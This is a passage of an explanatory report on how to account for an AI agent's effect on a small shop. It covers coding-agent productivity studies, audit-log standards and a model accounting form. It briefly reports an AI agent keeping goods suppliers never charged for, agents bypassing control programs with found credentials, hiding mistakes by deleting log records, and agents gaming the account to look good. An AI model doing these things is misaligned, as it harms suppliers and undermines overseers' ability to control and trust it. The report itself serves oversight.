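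Leinweber goes further and argues that nobody can measure the true cost of a trade, because it is the difference between the price paid and the price that would have prevailed without the trade, and nobody observes that second price. Leinweber still recommends the shortfall as a substitute, because people can reduce a cost without measuring it precisely. *Same Book, Different Fills* (2026) still uses a version of the shortfall for simulated orders in which the trader must buy or sell any remainder at the end, so the price paid includes the cost of waiting.

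### More code and few more users

Software development shows how far activity and results can diverge. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of AI tools in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code. The tools are autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that complete tasks on their own.

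The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who was similarly active at the same time in the previous year. They chose the previous year because developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately, which would have hidden part of the effect. The match also had to have proposed a code change on the corresponding day, because people tend to try new tools when they are busy. The researchers then compared how far each developer's output in weeks 21 to 30 after adoption had moved from its earlier average.

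| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | about 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The last column adds up effects estimated on different groups of developers, so it doesn't describe one group that adopted all three tools in turn.

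Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to people, who still have to review, combine and release the code. In their model, each stage needs both the previous stage's output and human effort. If only the previous stage's output grows, by a factor A, the next stage grows by:

```
[ 0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25 ]^(−1/3)
```

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula gives 54% more files for that increase, close to the measured 51%, and only 59% more even for unlimited code. The researchers chose the formula's numbers to fit the autocomplete results, so the close match is not an independent test.

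Several checks support the estimates for coding activity. Earlier field experiments found that autocomplete raised productivity by about 26%, not far from the 36% estimated here. The researchers also applied their method to two tools without AI. They found no lasting effect for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and a 23% increase in commits for Docker, which packages software. Even if all of that increase came from people adopting tools at busy times, most of the 109% estimated for supervised agents would remain.

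The estimate for releases is less reliable. Most developers had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, and the estimate excludes them, so it can't show whether AI helped people release software for the first time. It also varied by tool, from a 29% increase for Claude Code users to close to zero for users of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex. The study covers only public code and doesn't measure quality directly.

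The researchers measured downloads using app-store data on individual apps, without a matched comparison group of developers. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell.

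The new apps may be worse, or there may be too many for people to notice. The data can't distinguish between these explanations and cover barely a year of coding agents. They also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for some of the benefit. Still, an overseer who judged a coding agent by its commits could be badly wrong about how many people use what it makes.

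### Credit shared by several actors

An agent's share of the work is a poor guide to how much of the gain it caused. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of the functions in US developers' Python code. Utrecht University's account of the study, *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, reports that AI had raised productivity by only 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive.

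When people and agents depend on each other, their separate contributions may not add up to the total. Suppose the shop's agent and a clerk together earned the week's $220 margin on sales. Alone, the agent would have earned $40 and the clerk $100. The shop would therefore have made $120 less without the agent and $180 less without the clerk. These contributions add up to $300, $80 more than the two earned together.

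Shapley averaging credits the agent with $80 and the clerk with $140, so that the credits add up to the total. That may be a fair way to divide a bonus, but the $80 is the wrong figure for deciding whether to keep the agent. If the agent cost $100 a week to run, it would cost more than its credit, yet switching it off would save the shop $100 and lose it $120 of margin.

Contributions can also add up to less than the total change. If two agents both watch the stock and either would reorder in time to save $60 of sales, removing just one changes nothing, so an overseer who tested them one at a time would conclude that both were useless.

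Trajectories rarely settle how much each party contributed to a change, because they show what each party did and not what it would have done alone. Demirer and colleagues could count autonomous agents' commits but could not measure the agents' effect on releases, because the agents' code went into the developers' own projects. To find out, an owner has to observe some weeks in which one of the parties is absent.

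### Gains that are someone else's loss

An agent can cause a gain for its owner without creating anything of value. When GPT-6 Sol kept goods that its simulated suppliers had never charged for, it profited at the suppliers' expense. A milder form of this may occur among the app developers Demirer and colleagues studied, because people have limited time for apps and a new app may take its users from an older one.

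Whether the agent took sales from another seller also matters to the owner if both sellers belong to the same business. Suppose the owner has a second shop that sells the same shirts at the same margin, $5.50 each. If 15 of the agent's 40 customers would otherwise have bought there, $82.50 of the agent's margin only moved from one shop to the other. The first shop's books would be correct, but they would overstate the owner's overall gain by $82.50. An overseer therefore has to decide whose position to measure before estimating how much the agent changed it.

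### Whether to make a causal claim at all

Given these difficulties, an overseer might report only that the shop gained $150. Anyone with the two stock counts, the bank statement, the unpaid bills and the valuation rule can check that figure. Nobody can check in the same way what would have happened without the agent, and whoever chooses the baseline can choose one that suits them. The agent's provider might compare the result with a closed shop and claim $190, while a manager whose job was at risk might compare it with an unusually good week.

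If the report doesn't give a baseline, readers will supply their own. Someone who reads "the agent ran the shop and it gained $150" will probably credit the agent with all of it, which amounts to using the starting state as the baseline. The owner also has to decide whether to keep the agent, and can't do that from the plain change alone. On balance, it seems better to report both the plain change and the change relative to a baseline, but to keep them separate so that a dispute about the baseline doesn't cast doubt on the count of shirts.

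An owner can also test the baseline instead of assuming it, by letting the agent and the manager run the shop in alternate weeks, but this can take months. If weekly gains typically vary by $40 around their average, a true difference of $30 between them would be only about half a standard error after one week each, and would take about 15 weeks each to reach two standard errors.

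## What a complete account has to contain

The owner needs a form that anyone can fill in the same way each time. If the method for working out the result changed every week, the owner would learn little from trying the agent and the manager for 15 weeks each. The form below has eleven items, each of which prevents an error described in an earlier section.

| Item | What to write down | Error it prevents |
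|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Whose assets, which systems and which dates | Treating sales taken from the owner's second shop as a gain |
| Snapshots | Opening and closing positions from someone other than the agent | Relying on the agent's self-report |
| Quantities | A count of each type of asset, in its own units | Mistaking a change in price for a change in stock |
| Conversions | What each action used up and what it produced | Booking a profit on a mere swap, as Kidder Peabody's software did |
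| Debts and commitments | Unpaid bills, advance payments, standing orders and promises | Treating a late bill as a saving |
| Costs borne by others | People's time, free help and computing on another account | Crediting the agent with work that people did |
| Valuation basis | The rule for turning quantities into money, and the prices | Comparing an opening position at cost with a closing one at selling prices |
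| Outside confirmation | Which figures a bank, supplier or customer supports | Missing an error on both sides of the books |
| Coverage | How much of the known activity has an action record | Reading a gap in the log as a quiet week |
| Baseline | What would probably have happened without the agent | Crediting the agent with the whole change |
| Unexplained difference | What is left over, and how much is normal | Hiding a theft under "spoilage" |

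The owner should set the boundary before the week starts. Otherwise, whoever draws up the account could move it afterwards to leave out a bad result.

The account should list the shop's existing debts separately from its commitments, which will create debts later unless somebody cancels them. If the agent has placed a standing order for $400 of blank shirts every Monday, the account should list the order but not subtract $400 from net worth, because the shop will get the shirts in return.

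For outside confirmation, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends naming who checked a result, what evidence they used and how independent they were of the agent. "The supplier sent the owner an invoice for 100 blanks" meets that standard, unlike "purchases verified".

Coverage can be measured by value:

```
coverage = value of flows with an action record / value of all known flows
```

The shop's log has entries for buying, printing and selling, which come to $1,030. It has none for the $40 of damage or the $30 of computing, so its coverage is $1,030 / $1,100, or 94%. Even with coverage that high, someone who relied on the log alone would put the week's gain at $220 instead of $150, because both missing flows were losses and didn't offset each other. Coverage also leaves out flows that nobody has discovered, so a reader should look at it together with the unexplained difference.

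The owner should publish that difference even when it is embarrassing, along with a tolerance chosen before the count. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for evidence about individual decisions by AI systems, similarly keeps missing or conflicting evidence visible in the record and does not count it as a pass.

### Net effect, turnover, waste and blame

Few questions require all eleven items.

| Question | What the owner needs | Answer for the shop |
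|---|---|---|
| Net effect | Boundary, two snapshots with quantities and debts, valuation basis | +$150 at cost |
| Turnover | The same, plus a record of at least one flow in the shop's loop | $480 of sales and $550 of purchases |
| Waste | The same, plus the conversions | 10 blanks, worth $40 |
| Agent's contribution | The net effect and a baseline | +$30 compared with the manager |
| Blame | The trajectory, instructions, permissions and approvals | Undecided if the $400 order needed approval |

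Much current work on agent records concerns the last row. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026), a draft on how different kinds of evidence fit together, divides the problem into four questions: whether the agent had permission, which person authorized the action, what the agent did and whether the software enforced the rules. An owner could answer all four for every action and still not know whether the shop had made money. The owner can also calculate the $150 without knowing who approved anything.

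### The shop's week on one page

The form below uses the figures from earlier sections, including the fall in the price of blanks on Saturday evening and the owner's two hours of unpaid help.

```
T-SHIRT SHOP: MONDAY 00:00 TO SATURDAY 24:00

Boundary        The shop's cash, shirts and debts. Excludes the second shop.
Snapshots       Cash: bank statement. Shirts: owner's counts.
                Computing: AI provider's bill.

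Quantities                        opening      in     out   closing
                cash               $1,000    $480    $550      $930
                blank shirts           50     100      70        80
                printed shirts          0      60      40        20

Conversions     60 blanks + 60 printing jobs -> 60 printed shirts
                (The owner counted 60 on their return.)
Debts           $30 for computing
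Commitments     None
Costs borne     Owner's time: 2 hours at $25 = $50
by others       (not subtracted below)

Net worth                         opening   closing   change
                purchase cost      $1,200    $1,350    +$150
                replacement cost   $1,200    $1,250     +$50
                (price of a blank: $4 at the start, $3 at the end)

Confirmation    Supplier: 100 blanks, $400.   Printer: 60 shirts, $150.
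                Bank: all cash.               AI provider: $30.
                No outside record of the damage.
Coverage        3 of 5 known flows, or 94% by value
Baseline        Previous manager's ordinary week: +$120 at cost.
                Agent's contribution: +$30.
Unexplained     Cash $0, blanks 0, printed shirts 0. Tolerance: 0.
                First count: 10 blanks missing. The owner then found
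                10 wet blanks in the trash.
```

The last entry records the history of the difference. A zero alone would hide that the records were off by ten shirts until somebody looked in the trash, and the owner is the only witness to what was there.

Some costs become known only after the account closes. For example, the $48 refunded the following week for misprinted shirts relates to this week's sales. The owner should issue a corrected account showing a gain of $102 at cost, rather than charge the refunds to whoever runs the shop next. This matters most when the agent and the manager run the shop in alternate weeks.

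### What rules and standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). These records must help identify risks and major modifications, and help the provider and the business using the system to monitor it. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*.

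The article does not apply yet. The European Union has postponed it from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028, for those covered by product-safety laws. An agent that only sells T-shirts would probably not count as high-risk, but one that also screened job applicants might.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a more detailed proposal, specifies the fields of each log entry and requires a note wherever a crash has left a gap. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires on February 19, 2027, and still gives the old date for the AI Act.

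The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, offers guidance on similar questions. It defines auditability as the ability of authorized parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during and after a run. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, has the narrower purpose of securing agents' purchases with signed approvals and receipts, according to its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

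| Item | Article 12 | Sharif's draft | Bengio and colleagues | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Snapshots | No | No | No | No |
| Quantities | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Conversions | No | No | No | No |
| Debts and commitments | No | No | No | No |
| Costs borne by others | No | Partly | No | No |
| Valuation basis and prices | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
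| Outside confirmation | No | Partly | No | Yes, for purchases |
| Coverage | No | Partly | No | No |
| Baseline | No | No | No | No |
| Unexplained difference | No | No | No | No |

All four get a "partly" for the boundary because they define a system, a session, a chain of actions or a purchase, but do not specify whose assets to count.

They differ most in how they treat quantities. Bengio and colleagues recommend logging the full inputs and results of tool calls, so Monday's entry would show 100 blanks for $400. They also recommend keeping rejected plans, which could reveal a profitable offer that the agent turned down. To protect privacy, Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs in the log and replaces them with a hash, a code calculated from the contents. The owner would therefore have to keep the quantities in a separate system.

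A hash is weak protection for a short, predictable entry. Someone who knows the format of the shop's orders and the $4 price could calculate the hash for every quantity from 1 to 1,000 and find the match. At the speeds Sharif reports, this would take about a tenth of a second. An overseer who had lost the order could recover it this way, but so could a competitor with a copy of the log. AP2 guards against this by requiring a kind of signature that makes the hashed data unpredictable.

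Sharif's draft also has an optional field for an action's estimated cost. This field could hold computing costs, but the draft's example uses it for the £500 an agent is transferring. Adding up the field's values could therefore mix the cost of running an agent with the money it moved.

AP2 is the strongest of the four on outside confirmation because the seller signs the details of the order. It could also settle whether the owner approved the purchase. If the owner had signed a $300 limit in advance, the supplier's software would have to reject the $400 order. But a receipt shows that the supplier accepted an order, not that 100 blanks arrived. The specification also does not specify how long to keep the evidence or how to retrieve it, and Luitel adds that it does not determine who bears a loss. These details may change, since the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, is now using AP2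 as a starting point for its own specifications.

None of the four requires a stock count, a list of debts or a baseline. This is more a difference of purpose than a fault, since they are meant to trace actions and approvals. A company's ordinary accounts already include stock, debts and a valuation rule, but they usually cover the whole company over a year, so someone still has to draw up the equivalent for one agent over a week.

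### Records that are "complete by construction"

One proposed design seems to remove the need to measure coverage. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a central program that rules on each action an agent proposes and creates one record per decision. The systems that control the network, identities, devices and data then add to that record whether they carried out the decision. Tallam calls these records "complete by construction" because they don't depend on each programmer remembering to write a log entry.

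This would prevent many of the gaps in ordinary agent logs, but the records would be complete only for decisions that reach the central program. The ten wet blanks involved no decision, so they would still be missing.

Some decisions may not reach the program either. The design needs access to the agent's software at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. Tallam acknowledges that only one, just before a tool call takes effect, is available in every system, and that few systems expose the planning step. An agent could also bypass the program with a credential it had found, like the one in the PocketOS incident.

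*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) assumes, rather than shows, that interception is complete. Under this assumption, the firm has arranged its credentials so that every registered change to its main records, and every action that binds it, must pass through the control program. Even then, the paper's guarantees do not establish that the inputs were true, and they do not cover what happens outside the program's reach.

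In Tallam's tests on 1,000 artificial workflows, an auditor's reconstruction from only some of the records always included everything the agent had done. This result is not conclusive, because the agents and control systems were simulated. The tests also started from a full set of records and withheld some, so they don't show how often a real system would fail to create a record.

Tallam's report of the results also contradicts the paper's own definition, under which the list of things the agent might have done should get shorter as more records become available. The reported test found that the list never shrank. This may be a slip in wording, but a list that never gets shorter would not help an overseer rule anything out.

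In another test, Tallam deleted one random record from each of 2,000 logs. A hash chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions and missed the rest because they removed the last record, which no later entry refers to. The detection rate depends on the length of the log. In the shop's four-line log, a random deletion would go unnoticed a quarter of the time, and someone hiding a recent mistake would delete the last line on purpose. Regularly storing a signed copy of the latest hash raised detection to 100%.

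Sending records to an outside registry doesn't close this gap. Mih and colleagues state that registration proves only that a signed claim existed at a certain time.

An owner can test whether an agent's records are complete by looking for a record that matches each charge on the bank statement. A single unmatched charge would show that they are incomplete. If every charge has a match, the records of payments are probably complete, but the records of damage, promises or emails may still have gaps.

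### Cost, privacy and other objections

Storage is a minor cost. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. Storing full inputs and results instead of hashes would take more space, but the expense would still be small for most organizations.

Staff time costs more. If counting the shirts takes 20 minutes at $25 an hour, each count costs about $8, or about 6% of a $150 gain. After the first week, the shop needs only one count a week. A weekly count is worth the money if it regularly uncovers $40 of damage, but if nothing is ever missing, the owner could count once a month. A monthly count would still show the size of a loss, but not which week it happened.

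Privacy is a stronger objection to detailed logs, which may contain customers' names, addresses and messages. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers could target such logs. However, working out the net effect requires almost none of this information, since a count of 80 blank shirts contains no personal details. Assigning blame requires much more, but the owner can limit who sees which parts of the records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes separate views for different people. For example, an auditor would see the agent's permissions, and a customer would see only the actions that involved them.

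People may also have a right to have their data erased. Sharif's draft handles this by replacing an entry's contents with a marker that preserves the order of the log. The replacement erases any amounts in the entry, so the owner should copy the totals into the account first.

An account kept only in money would leave out effects that have no price, such as the 2,797 spam emails from Bottleneck Labs' test. Valuing them at 10 cents each would add about $280 to the costs, but that price would be arbitrary. It is better to list the number of emails and leave their value blank, so that readers can judge for themselves. Even then, the account would omit any effects that nobody had noticed.

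The hardest objection to answer is that an agent may learn to make the account look better without improving the business, for instance by selling off stock cheaply to raise its bank balance. A full account makes this harder because a gain on one line is often matched by a loss on another. But the agent could still save money in ways the account does not capture, such as treating suppliers badly.

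Someone other than the agent should therefore count what it gained, lost and spent, sometimes without notice. Developers should also avoid using the account as the only reward in training, where an agent has many chances to discover what the account misses. Merely reading the account creates less pressure to exploit those gaps, but an owner who keeps whichever agent has the best accounts still favors agents that are good at making their results look good.

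### What to keep when money is short

The opening snapshot is the most urgent item because the owner can't go back later and count the shirts that were in stock. Before the agent starts, the owner should count the stock, save the bank balance and list unpaid bills, then do the same at the end. Those two snapshots, plus one line stating the account's boundary and another stating the valuation basis, are enough to work out the net effect.

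The owner should next get an invoice directly from the supplier, which costs almost nothing and is enough to fill in the week's missing quantities. But the figures will fit whatever that one invoice contains, unless they imply an impossible quantity. The printer's invoice adds a check because it should be for 60 shirts. If it is for 65, the owner has found an unexplained difference.

The owner can add the baseline later, as long as they keep each week's account for comparison. They can also add coverage later, unless they plan to rely on the log without counting anything.

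*Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes a different minimum, a small bundle of evidence for each action with important outside effects. The bundle connects the rules for the action, the controls that applied while the agent ran and the checks made afterwards. This is the better starting point for an agent that releases medical records or sends legal notices, because the worst harm it could do might never appear in a balance. An account of an agent that buys, makes and sells things should start with the two counts.
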